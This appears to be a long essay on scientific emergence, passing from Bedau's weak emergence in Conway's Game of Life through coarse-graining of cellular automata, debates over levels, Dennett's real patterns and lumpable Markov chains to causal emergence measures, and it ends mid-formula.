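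Endless growth fits the definition less well. If a pattern settles, a simulation will eventually show it, but no finite simulation can show that a pattern will grow forever. To show that, someone has to recognise a gun or another repeating structure and argue from it, which is a shortcut. Bedau mentions infinitely long simulations only in a footnote and treats finite ones as the standard case. His other example avoids the difficulty by asking whether a pattern will, within 100 ticks, produce a glider that survives for at least 12. An all-dead board obviously won't and a lone glider obviously will, but he thinks most random patterns have to be run to find out.

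Conway proved that guns, gliders and patterns that absorb gliders can form logic gates in Life, and that these gates can form a computer that can run any program. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern in Life, whether it will ever settle down.

### No faster route than running the rule

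Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its result with less work than going through the process itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, explains the idea with a process that is not irreducible. A colony of bacteria starts from one cell, and every bacterium divides once per generation. There are several ways to calculate how many there will be after 16 generations:

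- Go through the generations and add one for every bacterium present, which takes 65,535 additions.
- Go through the generations and double the total each time, which takes 16 doublings.
- Work out 2¹⁶ by starting from 2 and squaring four times, which takes four multiplications.

No such saving exists for an irreducible process. Bedau's later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* treats irreducibility and weak emergence as the same thing. Wolfram conjectures that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and thinks irreducible systems are common in nature.

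Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram neither proves this nor makes clear what counts as a step of work. The nearest thing to a proof is Turing's result that no single method can predict every program. But several methods could still each cover a large class of programs. So being able to build a computer in Life doesn't show that running the R pentomino is the only way to learn its fate.

The word "simulation" is also imprecise. In 1984 Bill Gosper published an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, that stores and reuses the results for blocks of cells it has already processed, so it can jump a regular pattern millions of ticks ahead. Hashlife doesn't update the whole board tick by tick, but it doesn't provide a formula either. Bedau allows for such cases by saying that properties differ in how far one can derive them without simulation, so weak emergence comes in degrees.

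### What nobody has proved

Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino needs simulation, and that there may be none. This raises the suspicion that weak emergence is just in the mind, a name for calculations that people have not yet managed to shorten.

Bedau replies that the definition concerns which derivations exist, not which ones anybody has found. If a new Newton discovered a shortcut for some class of systems, on his view, we would change our minds about which of their properties were weakly emergent, but the facts about them would be the same. Speed doesn't matter either. A being with the powers that Laplace imagined might finish a simulation in what looked to us like an instant, but it would still have gone through every step. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) keeps the link with simulation, describing emergence as something one can learn about only by running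 the system, but gives up the objectivity by making emergence depend on an observer who judges whether the result was expected.

Bedau's reply seems right. Whether a short proof exists doesn't depend on who is looking for it. And because D is part of the definition, the answer doesn't change when physicists adopt a new theory, as it does under Hempel and Oppenheim's definition. But the reply offers no evidence. People believe the R pentomino has no shortcut because nobody has found one, and failed attempts at derivation were also the usual evidence for Broad's kind of emergence. Bedau thinks unproved claims of this sort can still have substantial empirical support.

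### Knives, guns and accidents

This definition covers a great many cases. Whether the R pentomino has an even number of live cells after 1000 ticks is presumably weakly emergent, since nobody seems to have a way to find out except by simulation. Bedau accepts that, as far as anyone knows, indefinitely many arbitrary states of the Life board qualify, and that a knife's capacity to slice a loaf may also qualify, relative to its molecules. He isn't troubled by this, and says that weak emergence is the rule and that it is up to scientists to find the interesting cases.

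In his later paper, Bedau explains what makes a case interesting. An irregular mess of cells might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and the only explanation would be the history of the individual cells. A glider gun can emit the same six gliders, but it would have emitted six more if something had destroyed those, and any other arrangement of cells that made up such a gun would have done the same. Similarly, a transit strike can put so many cars on the road that a jam would have formed whichever drivers had gone out. Bedau thinks that regularities like these reveal an objective structure at the macro-level. He sees no such structure in the accidental stream, whose autonomy depends only on what people are able to follow.

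This is a good distinction, but it hardly depends on the need to simulate. The gun in Bedau's example fires every 46 ticks. After running it through one full cycle on an otherwise empty board, anyone can work out by multiplication when the thousandth glider will leave. The regularity that makes the gun interesting also makes further simulation unnecessary, so on the original definition its long-run behaviour has a weaker claim to be emergent than the accident does.

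### Whose levels?

Conway chose the rule D for the Game of Life, but any D proposed for a natural system is a hypothesis that could be wrong. Bedau says that weak emergence applies directly to natural systems, whether or not anyone has modelled them, because their local interactions produce their future states step by step. They "simulate" themselves, in what he admits is a trivial sense. But then a tornado is weakly emergent only relative to the rule that air and dust actually follow. If a programmer writes a simplified rule for air and finds that only running it reveals the vortex, this shows weak emergence relative to the simplified rule, not necessarily the real one.

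Traffic models illustrate this gap. In one of the simplest, the road is a row of cells, and a car moves one cell to the right whenever the next cell is empty. If a richer model of this kind produces a jam that nobody could derive without running it, that is a mathematical fact about the model. To conclude that jams on a real motorway are weakly emergent, one also has to show that drivers follow the model's rule, or that their departures from it don't make the jams derivable without simulation. This step is easy to skip because "cars" and "jams" refer both to things in the program and to things on the road. The programmer put the cars into the model, the jams appeared when it ran, and the road itself then seems to have been shown to have two levels.

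Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, use a notation that keeps these apart. They distinguish the states of the world, W, from the states of a micro theory, A, and of a macro theory, B:

```
micro theory A  -------->  macro theory B
        ^                        ^
         \                      /
          \                    /
                world W
```

A simulation tests the arrow from A to B but not the arrows from W. Carroll and Parola point out that the macro theory may describe some states of the world that the micro theory does not.

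In the *Principia*, for example, Newton showed that if a gas consisted of particles that repelled their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to distance, halving its volume would double its pressure. The derivation is valid, and the law holds for real gases to a good approximation, but gases don't consist of such particles. Newton left the question of whether they did to physical inquiry. A real system can thus fit a macro-level model and still have parts quite different from the model's, which limits what Hawthorne's argument on the everything-list can establish. Whether the grains and birds in the standard models of sandpiles and flocks resemble real ones is a separate question from whether the models fit.

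### Coarse-graining 256 automata

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tested the assumption made so far that when a rule is irreducible, its large-scale behaviour is unpredictable too. They used the 256 "elementary" automata that Wolfram had studied, each of which runs on a single row of black or white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight possible neighbourhoods and so 2⁸ = 256 rules.

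They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a function P that turns each block into one coarse cell. They also needed a new rule B for the coarse cells. The two had to satisfy an exact condition for every starting row a:

P(A applied N times to a) = B applied once to P(a)

Running the original rule for N ticks and then blurring the picture has to give the same result as blurring the picture first and then running the coarse rule once.

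Rule 128 is the easiest case. A cell is black at the next tick only if it and both its neighbours are black now. We can group the cells into pairs and treat each pair as one coarse cell, which is black only when both its cells are. In a row of six cells, the middle two are both black after two ticks only if all six were black at the start, because each tick removes a cell from each end of a black run. So after two ticks a coarse cell is black exactly when it and its two coarse neighbours were black at the start, which is rule 128 again.

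Rule 146 is more surprising, since it produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only when all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, because under rule 146 three neighbouring black cells can only come from five neighbouring black cells at the previous tick. Wide black regions therefore shrink at a constant rate, whatever happens around them. Running rule 146 for three ticks on all 512 possible rows of nine cells is enough to confirm that the match always holds. Changing a cell inside a mixed block may have effects that spread through the fine picture without limit, but the coarse picture stays the same as long as the change doesn't turn the block completely black.

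The search covered every way of mapping blocks of up to four cells onto two colours. A second method merged as few block states as possible and allowed more colours. Together, the two methods found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they found no coarse-graining for these rules only because their computing power was limited.

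The results for irreducible rules are less impressive than the total suggests. Israeli and Goldenfeld's first report, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, names rule 110 as the only elementary rule with proven irreducibility, since one can build a universal computer in it. They found a predictable coarse version of rule 110 by using the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. If P makes a block of five black when it contains that sequence and white otherwise, the coarse row is entirely white from the first coarse tick onwards. This is correct but gives almost no information about what rule 110 does. Rule 146 has a much more informative coarse version, but nobody had proved it irreducible. The same was true of rules 18, 54 and 126, whose coarse versions go blank at once. The best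 example is a universal automaton outside the 256 elementary rules, which Albert and Culik had built with 14 states per cell, leaving part of its rule open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting cells keep their state, they found a four-state coarse version in which nothing ever changes, and which tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

One non-trivial case refutes the claim that an irreducible rule has no predictable macro-level. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually want only coarse information. Their result does not refute Bedau's definition, which applies to one macrostate at a time. Under rule 146, a shortcut predicts the position of a wide black region, so that position is not weakly emergent, but the exact colour of a cell a million ticks from now may well be. His claim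 that weak emergence is irreducibility is harder to defend, unless he means the irreducibility of a particular question rather than of a system. The word "emergence" also tends to cover both a macro-level with simple laws of its own and the need to simulate the parts. The experiment separates the two, because such laws allow people to stop simulating the parts.

Tabatabaei Ghomi turns this into a dilemma. Irreducibility rules out prediction only to the highest standard of precision. If emergence means unpredictability to that standard, then every natural phenomenon is emergent and the term is useless. If it means unpredictability to some lower standard, irreducibility no longer guarantees it, and somebody has to choose the standard. The first half seems right. Bedau could reply to the second that P can be both coarse and exact, such as "this block is completely black", so the standard need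 not be vague, although someone still has to choose P.

### How full the board will be

Some coarse properties of Life have proved hard to derive from its rules. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, compared several ways of predicting its macroscopic properties. Simple "mean-field" models, which average over the whole board, predicted them well, but only after he had fitted the models to simulation data. A model that started from the rule for cells was far off, and so was one at an intermediate scale.

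A textbook calculation shows how such a prediction can go wrong. Let p be the fraction of cells that are live, and assume that each cell's neighbours are live or dead independently of one another. Counting the ways to get two or three live neighbours out of eight gives the fraction at the next tick:

p′ = 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p)

If p is 0.37, so is p′, and the formula predicts that a moderately full board will stay about 37 per cent full. In simulations, large random boards end up about 3 per cent full. Live cells survive in small clusters, so after a few ticks a cell's neighbours are no longer independent, as the formula assumes.

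Schmickl's result supports Bedau's view that people often have to simulate. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't establish strong emergence in the sense used so far. The rule for cells fixes the number of live cells at every tick, and a simulation derives it. Only a set of approximations failed, and a better one might succeed.

### Software and maps

In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott calls a phenomenon emergent if people can describe it in terms that do not depend on the phenomena underneath, whether or not it is hard to predict. He uses software as his model. A specification for a program that sorts names says what the result must be, and programmers can meet it in different languages and on different machines. The computation as people describe it is real, but the only action is at the lowest level, where electrons move, and the sorting stops if the power is cut. In the same way, Abbott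 thinks that sciences other than physics study real entities with their own laws, while every interaction between those entities reduces to physical forces. Quanta Magazine has reported on researchers who also use the software comparison and look for macro-level rules that need no information from lower levels.

The comparison explains how a level can be autonomous without having new powers. It also allows the lone glider to count as emergent again, since one can state its speed and direction without mentioning births and deaths. It explains less about where levels come from. Engineers know which description matters because they write a specification before they build the system, but the weather has no specification. Descriptions that leave out the parts, such as "weighs more than a kilogram", are also easy to find.

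For Carroll and Parola the main thing is the map from A to B. They distrust "novel" and "unexpected" as matters of personal judgement, and "impossible to derive" because perhaps nobody has derived the property yet. Their basic requirement is the one that Israeli and Goldenfeld imposed, except that it may hold only approximately and only for some states. The map also has to stay the same over time, since otherwise anyone could adjust it at every moment until it fitted. They then sort cases as follows:

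- Type 0 requires only such a map, with no division into parts. Classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics in this way when entanglement and interference don't matter.
- In Type 1, each macro-level part consists of a local group of micro-level parts. The map may be simple, as when astronomers replace the Earth by its centre of mass (Type 1a), or it may need an explicit list of cases (Type 1b).
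- In Type 2, macro-level things depend on widely scattered parts, as a treaty does.
- In Type 3, the macro theory contains something that the micro theory lacks altogether. This is close to strong emergence.

Carroll and Parola put the glider in Type 1b because they think no definition of a glider is much shorter than a list of the cell patterns that count as one. But that list has only 16 small patterns, so the map is incompressible mainly because the list is already short.

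Carroll and Parola often reach the opposite verdict from Bedau. They count a lone glider as emergent because it follows a reliable macro-level law, which is the reason Bedau says its position is not emergent. The end of the R pentomino's growth is one of Bedau's best examples, but Carroll and Parola would need a macro theory that predicted it, and nobody has one. Their choice fits better with how scientists use macro-level descriptions, which is to predict things without following the parts. But a map that sends every micro-state to the same macro-state also meets their basic requirement, although the resulting theory predicts nothing of interest. They expressly leave aside when useful patterns exist and how to measure them.

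## Who chooses the wholes and the levels

Carroll and Parola leave aside which maps from the micro-level to the macro-level are worth having, and Bedau leaves it to scientists to find the macrostates that matter. Some critics think that this choice does nearly all the work in a claim of emergence. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can call any collection of parts a whole.
2. Anyone can call any function of the states of those parts a macro-level property.
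3. For almost any collection, some of those functions give a property that the whole has and its parts lack.
4. So anyone who looks for a whole with new properties will find one, whatever the system is like.

If the argument works, calling a system emergent tells us what somebody looked for and hardly anything about the system.

Some metaphysicians accept the first step literally and hold that any things, such as the Moon and your left shoe, make up a further thing. The argument requires only a definition of emergence with no rule about which collections count, and most definitions have no such rule. The second step relies on the proof that supervenience is the same as functional dependence, and on the large number of functions. Five Life cells have 2⁵ = 32 joint states. A yes-or-no property sorts those states into two groups, so there are 2³² such properties, more than four billion.

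Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a deliberately silly example, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is defined as exactly as the Earth's centre of gravity, and it supervenes on the socks just as strictly. He thinks the two points have the same metaphysical status, and he looks for the difference between them in their usefulness to physicists.

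### A glider and a scatter

Any five live cells that are far apart on a large, busy Game of Life board can be grouped together and called a scatter. The scatter has a centre and is several hundred cells wide, and a glider has a centre and is three cells wide. No single cell has either width. Having properties that the parts lack therefore does not distinguish the glider from the scatter.

The glider and the scatter do differ in how much one must know to predict them. Whether a cell is live at the next tick depends on that cell and its eight neighbours. Predicting the next states of the scatter's five cells therefore requires the current states of 45 cells. Predicting them two ticks ahead requires 125, and ten ticks ahead 2205, nearly all of them outside the scatter. For a glider on an otherwise empty board, its position, direction and stage in the four-tick cycle are enough to predict it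 at every later tick. This prediction also depends on the surroundings being empty, but that only has to be stated once.

So some wholes are better than others, but prediction doesn't single out the glider. If we put a block, which is a square of four live cells that never changes, a long way behind the glider, we can call all nine cells a "glock". The glock also follows a law: its two parts move apart by one cell diagonally every four ticks. This law is as reliable as the glider's. A glock does seem to be just two things, and its law seems to add nothing to theirs. But that is an objection about economy, since the glock's law makes no false predictions.

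### How many levels are there?

Someone could accept that gliders are real wholes and still doubt that wholes come in levels. The emergentists Kim describes thought that systems begin to show new properties as their organisation becomes more complex, which already suggests an ordering. The layered view of nature is usually called the "layer cake". Baxendale argues in *The Layer Cake Model of the World and Non-Reductive Physicalism* that non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend on physical ones without reducing to them, still rely on this view.

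George Conger, an early sympathiser, counted 25 levels, according to *From Crisp to Confounded*, an introduction to his 1925 paper on the doctrine of levels. They included electrons, spiral nebulae, families, perceptual reflexes and sentiments, and he distinguished them by how the various sciences carry out their investigations. His contemporary Conwy Lloyd Morgan thought that humans were not capable of counting the instances of emergence. Another contemporary, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, thought any particular number of levels was arbitrary, because "life" and "mind" were only the last stages of very long series of smaller emergences.

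The philosopher William Hasker later suggested that the weaker one's definition of emergence, the more levels one will find. This is the arbitrariness argument applied to levels, because if any new property is enough for a new level, people can define as many levels as they like.

Conger also disliked the words "higher" and "lower", which suggest position in space and superior value. He proposed reading "higher" as "further along in a development". That removes the suggestion of rank, but it makes each level a stage in a history, even though a cell and its atoms exist at the same time.

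In 1958, Paul Oppenheim (Hempel's co-author) and Hilary Putnam proposed a more exact version of the layer cake, with six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the bottom level was supposed to divide completely into things one level down. *Looking for Levels* discusses biological counterexamples to rules of this kind, and they are easy to find. A human body does not divide completely into cells, because bone contains mineral crystals outside any cell, and blood contains plasma. The jar of helium is also a problem for the rule, since helium atoms do not normally combine into molecules.

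Kim once wrote that talk of levels might turn out to be "only a figure of speech, a harmless but suggestive metaphor". One of his objections is that philosophers confuse two orderings. Atoms, molecules and cells form a series of parts and wholes, but a functional property and the state that realises it do not. In his example of the animal in neural state N, the pain and N both belong to the whole animal, so they are on the same level in a hierarchy of parts and wholes. Someone who calls pain "higher" than N must therefore mean higher in some other respect.

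Markus Eronen, who wrote a chapter on levels for a volume edited by Brooks, DiFrisco and Wimsatt, has argued that biologists should discuss composition and scale separately. Some rotifers, for example, are animals with roughly a thousand cells, yet they are smaller than a single human egg cell. The egg ranks above the rotifer by size but below it in the layer cake. Composition alone doesn't rank them, because neither is part of the other.

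In *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, Potochnik and McGill (2012) make a similar proposal, mainly for ecology. They reject universal, discrete levels and recommend studying causal processes at different scales, which allows for "quasi levels". In the later *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik considers two ways of saving the idea of levels. Some philosophers define levels more precisely, and others treat them as a rough heuristic that may have exceptions. She thinks that each strategy has drawbacks and that having different people pursue both makes matters worse. The abstract of a 2022 conference talk, *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, goes further and proposes keeping the word "levels" only for narrow uses such as the levels of a building.

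William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, is the best-known defender of levels, though he abandons much of the layer-cake picture. He treats something as real, or "robust", if people can detect it in several independent ways. He describes levels as peaks of regularity and predictability among the many ways matter can be organised. Atoms are at such a peak, because chemists and physicists can learn a lot about how atoms behave without asking what is inside them, while objects a few times larger or smaller may not follow such simple rules. On this view, scientists discover levels by finding where the simple regularities are.

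Wimsatt thinks the peaks are no longer distinct at some higher levels. A biologist can divide an organism into physiological systems, into cells with a common developmental fate, or into features that depend on a common set of genes, and the boundaries of these divisions cut across one another. Wimsatt calls the most tangled regions "causal thickets". His account seems to be a good defence of some levels, since it makes their existence an empirical question. But it doesn't guarantee that the mind, for example, is on a level of its own.

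Waaler (2017), in *Vagueness in Emergent Levels*, objects that any such boundary will be vague. Just as no exact number of grains turns a few grains of corn into a heap, Waaler thinks no exact point separates one emergent level from the next. He argues that the conditions people place on emergence, such as novelty, are too weak, too vague or too arbitrary, and concludes that the least bad option is to deny that nature has emergent levels. I think vagueness is a weaker objection than thickets. No exact height separates hills from mountains, yet Everest is clearly a mountain. A peak of regularity could likewise be obvious even if nobody can say exactly where it ends.

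### Scope instead of level

Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argues that the usual account is circular because people explain emergent properties as those that appear at a new level, then identify levels by their emergent properties. He replaces "level" with "scope" and "resolution". The scope of a description is the set of components and the period of time it covers. Its resolution is the finest distinction it draws. A macro-level description has a wider scope than a micro-level one, a coarser resolution, or both.

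If two descriptions of a system differ only in resolution, any property that shows up in the coarse one can also be found by coarse-graining the fine one. Ryan concludes that the property was there all along but had been overlooked. He calls such properties weakly emergent and attributes them to a limitation of the observer.

If two descriptions differ only in scope, the narrower one can really lack the property. Ryan's clearest example is a Möbius strip, a band with a single twist and only one side, built from a ring of triangles. Removing any triangle leaves a surface with two sides, so only the whole ring is one-sided. Ryan calls properties of this kind novel, and he calls the smallest set of components that has a property that property's minimal macrostate.

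Another of his examples is a method for sharing a secret number. A small version does all arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. Suppose the secret is 4 and a second number, chosen at random, is 5. One person receives the value of 4 + 5x at x = 1, which is 2, and another receives the value at x = 2, which is 0. Neither can work out the secret alone. The first person, for example, knows only that the secret plus the random number leaves remainder 2, and every secret from 0 to 6 fits that equally well. Together, the two can subtract to find the random number, 0 − 2 = 5 modulo 7, and then the secret, 2 − 5 = 4 modulo 7.

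Ryan's framework also helps identify properties that people assign to the wrong thing. A key's power to open a door belongs to the key and the lock together. The smell of ammonia, a popular example of emergence, belongs to the gas and a nose together.

However, replacing levels with scope doesn't stop anyone from choosing arbitrary wholes. Someone can pick any five squares on a Life board. Whether an even number of them are live depends on all five, and the states of any four don't determine it, just as one number doesn't determine the secret. So this property has a minimal macrostate too. Ryan adds that independent components can't produce emergent properties. If that rules out the five squares, it also rules out the secret, because the two numbers in that example are independent of each other when every secret is equally likely. He concedes that an observer still has to decide which properties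 to associate with a system. Once the observer has chosen them, the system's boundary follows from their minimal macrostates.

### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett replies to the arbitrariness argument that some groupings let people describe or predict the world more efficiently. He illustrates this with six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which made five black bars, and then added random noise. The noise ranges from very little in one picture to enough to hide the bars in another. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the noise has changed only nine dots, one can instead send "bars, except for these nine". Ten bits are enough to identify a dot, so listing the exceptions takes 90 bits.

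Describing the bars saves fewer bits as the noise increases. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in two of Dennett's pictures, numbering the 225 exceptions would take 2250 bits, which is more than listing every dot would take. A more efficient code can still describe such a picture in about 730 bits, plus a few for the bars. In the noisiest picture, the bars are gone, so mentioning them saves nothing.

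By Dennett's criterion, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. A pattern of dots rewritten as a string of letters and digits would look random to us, but it would still be real by this criterion.

This gives a reason to prefer gliders to scatters and glocks. Listing every cell on a board of 1000 by 1000 takes a million bits. If the board holds only a glider, 24 bits are enough, ten each for its row and column and four for its direction and stage. Naming a scatter gives no such saving, because the rest of a busy board must still be listed. Treating a glider and a distant block as one glock saves nothing over describing them separately.

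But the cells can be described briefly too. The positions of the glider's five cells take 100 bits to specify, and together with the rule they fix the board's entire future. Once the rule is known, describing the board as a glider saves only 76 bits, however long the history. It mainly saves the work of applying the rule.

Dennett gives a more dramatic example, a chess-playing computer that could be built in Life from on the order of 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew nothing about it would have to update trillions of cells to find out what happened next, but someone who recognised a chess computer could look for a good move and predict that the machine would play it. The prediction would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might break the machine, but Dennett thinks the saving in computation can be worth the errors.

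He doesn't think that there is always a single best pattern. Imagine two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer by making more bets. Dennett also imagines them predicting a person's behaviour from rival accounts of what she believes. The accounts could disagree on important occasions, each winning some of the time, and he holds that there might be no deeper fact to settle which was right. In such a case, he says, the choice of pattern would be up to the observer. (Researchers who explain trained neural networks face a similar problem when several explanations fit the same network.)

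In 1997 James McAllister raised a related difficulty for the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward. As McAllister recalls it, data contain many patterns, but Bogen and Woodward held that the world contains relatively few phenomena, so they needed a way to tell which patterns were evidence of a phenomenon. He thought they had no coherent answer. Dennett partly avoids the problem by allowing many real patterns, but this makes "this pattern is real" a weaker claim than it sounds.

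Later philosophers have tried to make the criterion more exact. Martínez, for example, bases an account on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given something else as input. This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a very long record, but for a picture of 900 dots it can determine whether there is any saving in length.

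### Fifteen groupings of four states

A very small system shows how much the dynamics can settle without an observer. It has four states and changes at random at every tick. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. State 4 stays put. Each row below gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the four:

```
from     to 1    to 2    to 3    to 4

 1       1/3     1/3     1/3      0
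 2       1/3     1/3     1/3      0
 3       1/3     1/3     1/3      0
 4        0       0       0       1
```

This is a Markov chain, because the past adds no information about the future once the present state is known. A coarse-graining sorts the four micro-states into groups called macro-states. It is lumpable if, for any macro-states A and B (which may be the same), every micro-state in A has the same total probability of moving into B at the next tick. The probability of moving into each macro-state then depends only on the current macro-state, not on which of its micro-states the system is in. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for cellular automata is the same requirement applied to deterministic systems.

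The grouping {1,2,3},{4} passes. States 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1 of staying in their group, and state 4 always stays where it is, so the macro-level state never changes.

The grouping {1,2},{3,4} fails because the probability of moving into {1,2} is 2/3 from state 3 but 0 from state 4. Knowing only that the system is in {3,4} is therefore not enough to give a single probability for what happens next. That probability also depends on the system's past. If the system has just come from {1,2}, it must be in state 3, because neither 1 nor 2 leads to 4. If it has been in {3,4} for the last twenty ticks and all four states were equally likely at the start, it is almost certainly in state 4 and will stay there.

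There are 15 ways to sort four states into groups. To count the ones that pass, start with those that leave state 4 by itself. There are five ways to sort the other three states, and all five pass, because those states have identical rows in the table. Now suppose that state 4 shares a group with some of the others. State 4 always stays in its group, so the others in the group must always stay in it too. That happens only if the group contains all of 1, 2 and 3. So six groupings pass:

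- {1},{2},{3},{4}
- {1,2},{3},{4}
- {1,3},{2},{4}
- {2,3},{1},{4}
- {1,2,3},{4}
- {1,2,3,4}

The other nine groupings fail regardless of anyone's interests. This refutes the strong form of the arbitrariness argument, which holds that any grouping is as good as any other. But the dynamics still allow six groupings, including one that groups nothing and one that lumps everything together. Only {1,2,3},{4} has exactly two macro-states, but nothing in the table requires two.

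### Questions and answers

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, also consider what an observer can measure. They try to explain how the macro-states of physics can depend on us and still have physical effects. Entropy cannot be only a measure of our ignorance, they point out, because an ice cube would then melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. Macro-states cannot be purely objective either, because there should then be a single correct set of them. Physicists successfully describe the same fluid both by its overall temperature and pressure and by local densities that vary from place to place.

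Their method starts with whatever the observer can measure. These measurements define a first coarse-graining, which usually isn't Markovian because coarse-graining a Markov chain generally destroys the Markov property. The observer then groups together measurement histories that give the same probabilities for all future measurements. These groups are called causal states. They are always Markovian, they predict future measurements as well as the full history does, and no simpler set of states predicts equally well.

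This can mean splitting a macro-state or merging several. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, so the present field isn't enough to predict it. Splitting the macro-state by present magnetisation removes the need for the history. In some liquid crystals, an observer might record the average direction of the rod-shaped molecules as an arrow. The molecules are the same either way round, so the observer can merge states whose arrows point in opposite directions.

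The four-state chain needs both operations. Suppose an observer can tell only whether the system is in {1,2} or {3,4}. The coarsest lumpable grouping that keeps this distinction is {1,2},{3},{4}, which splits the second group. But states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to the same future, so the observer can merge them for prediction, leaving {1,2,3} and {4}. In this chain, any measurement that can take at least two values leads to the same two groups, given a long enough record. The six remaining groupings are reduced to one because the observer wants to make predictions with as few states as possible.

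Other systems can be grouped into macro-states in more than one equally good way. Imagine a red lamp and a blue lamp that each switch between on and off every second. Together they have four states. An observer who measures only the red lamp gets two macro-states, "red on" and "red off", which always alternate. An observer who measures only the blue lamp gets "blue on" and "blue off", which also always alternate. Both groupings are lumpable, have two macro-states and allow perfect prediction, and neither is a coarse-graining of the other.

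Shalizi and Moore accept this. The initial measurements reflect what an observer can detect and wants to predict, and the dynamics then determine the causal states. They conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", although each question has a definite answer. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's later book *Brainchildren* connects this work with his patterns. Dennett considers a single picture or series, whereas causal states describe the statistics of a whole collection, for which the minimal model has been proved essentially unique. The proof doesn't settle Dennett's case of Jones and Brown, because Jones deliberately gives up some accuracy to save effort, while causal states lose none.

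Shalizi and Moore also define one set of variables as emerging from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and can be predicted more efficiently. Efficiency is the share of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, whose total energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict its value a millisecond later, an efficiency of 87 per cent. Specifying the state of all the atoms takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which about half help predict their state a nanosecond later. The energy therefore emerges from the atoms, even though the atoms' state is predicted over a shorter time, which is much easier.

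The chain gives a similar result. If all four states are equally likely, knowing the exact state takes 2 bits, of which only 0.81 bear on the future. Knowing whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4} takes 0.81 bits, all of which bear on the future. Ryan would not count the argon as emergence, because its energy is a sum over the atoms and he holds that sums and averages create nothing new. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "emergence". Ryan asks whether a property is missing from the parts, while Shalizi and Moore ask whether a coarser description is better at predicting its own future states.

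### What a choice costs

Another way to choose a grouping is by how useful it is. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) takes what it calls a utilitarian approach, which expresses the practical benefit of compressing a system's states as a formula and then looks for the coarse-graining that maximises it. Suppose that someone wants to know whether the four-state chain will be in state 4 at the next tick, and would like to track as few macro-states as possible. The single lump {1,2,3,4} can't answer the question. The other five survivors all answer it perfectly, and {1,2,3},{4} does so with the fewest macro-states. Someone who needs a running record of visits to state 1 should use {1},{2,3},{4} instead. If avoiding errors matters less than keeping the number of macro-states low, it may even be worth using a grouping that isn't lumpable, which is roughly what Jones does.

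The level is subjective in the sense that it depends on an observer's interests, but those interests don't settle every question about it. Similarly, the shortest road from Paris depends on the destination, but a traveller who has chosen one can still be wrong about which road is shortest. An observer of macro-states chooses what to predict and how much error to accept, but can't make {1,2},{3,4} lumpable by wanting it to be. The interests needn't be deliberate or human. Dennett borrows an example from Wimsatt in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Evolution settled which grouping each animal uses, but the individual insects exist whichever grouping is used.

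This relativity is a problem for anyone who thinks that a system has one true level regardless of what people ask about it, but not for someone who claims only that a macro-level description predicts well. Some researchers hope to find such a level from the transition probabilities alone, with measures such as effective information. But any such measure must give the two lamps the same score, because swapping red and blue leaves the table of transition probabilities unchanged.

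## Measures that claim to find the right level

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed comparing levels by how much a system's present state determines its next one. They compute the effective information at the micro-level and at every possible coarse-graining, and the level with the highest value is causally the most informative. If that is a macro-level, they call this causal emergence. They grant that the micro-level mechanisms completely fix the macro-level ones, so this is not Broad's kind of emergence. Even so, in Quanta Magazine's *A theory of reality as more than the sum of its parts* (2017), Hoel, the idea's main advocate, called it a way of claiming that a description in terms of agents, beings with intentions and goals, is "really real".

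### From 0.81 bits to 1 bit

To find the effective information, one imagines an experiment. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records where it goes at the next tick. If every setting leads to the same result, the present state makes no difference and the effective information is zero. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

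EI = (1/n) × the sum, over all n states, of D(row of that state, average row)

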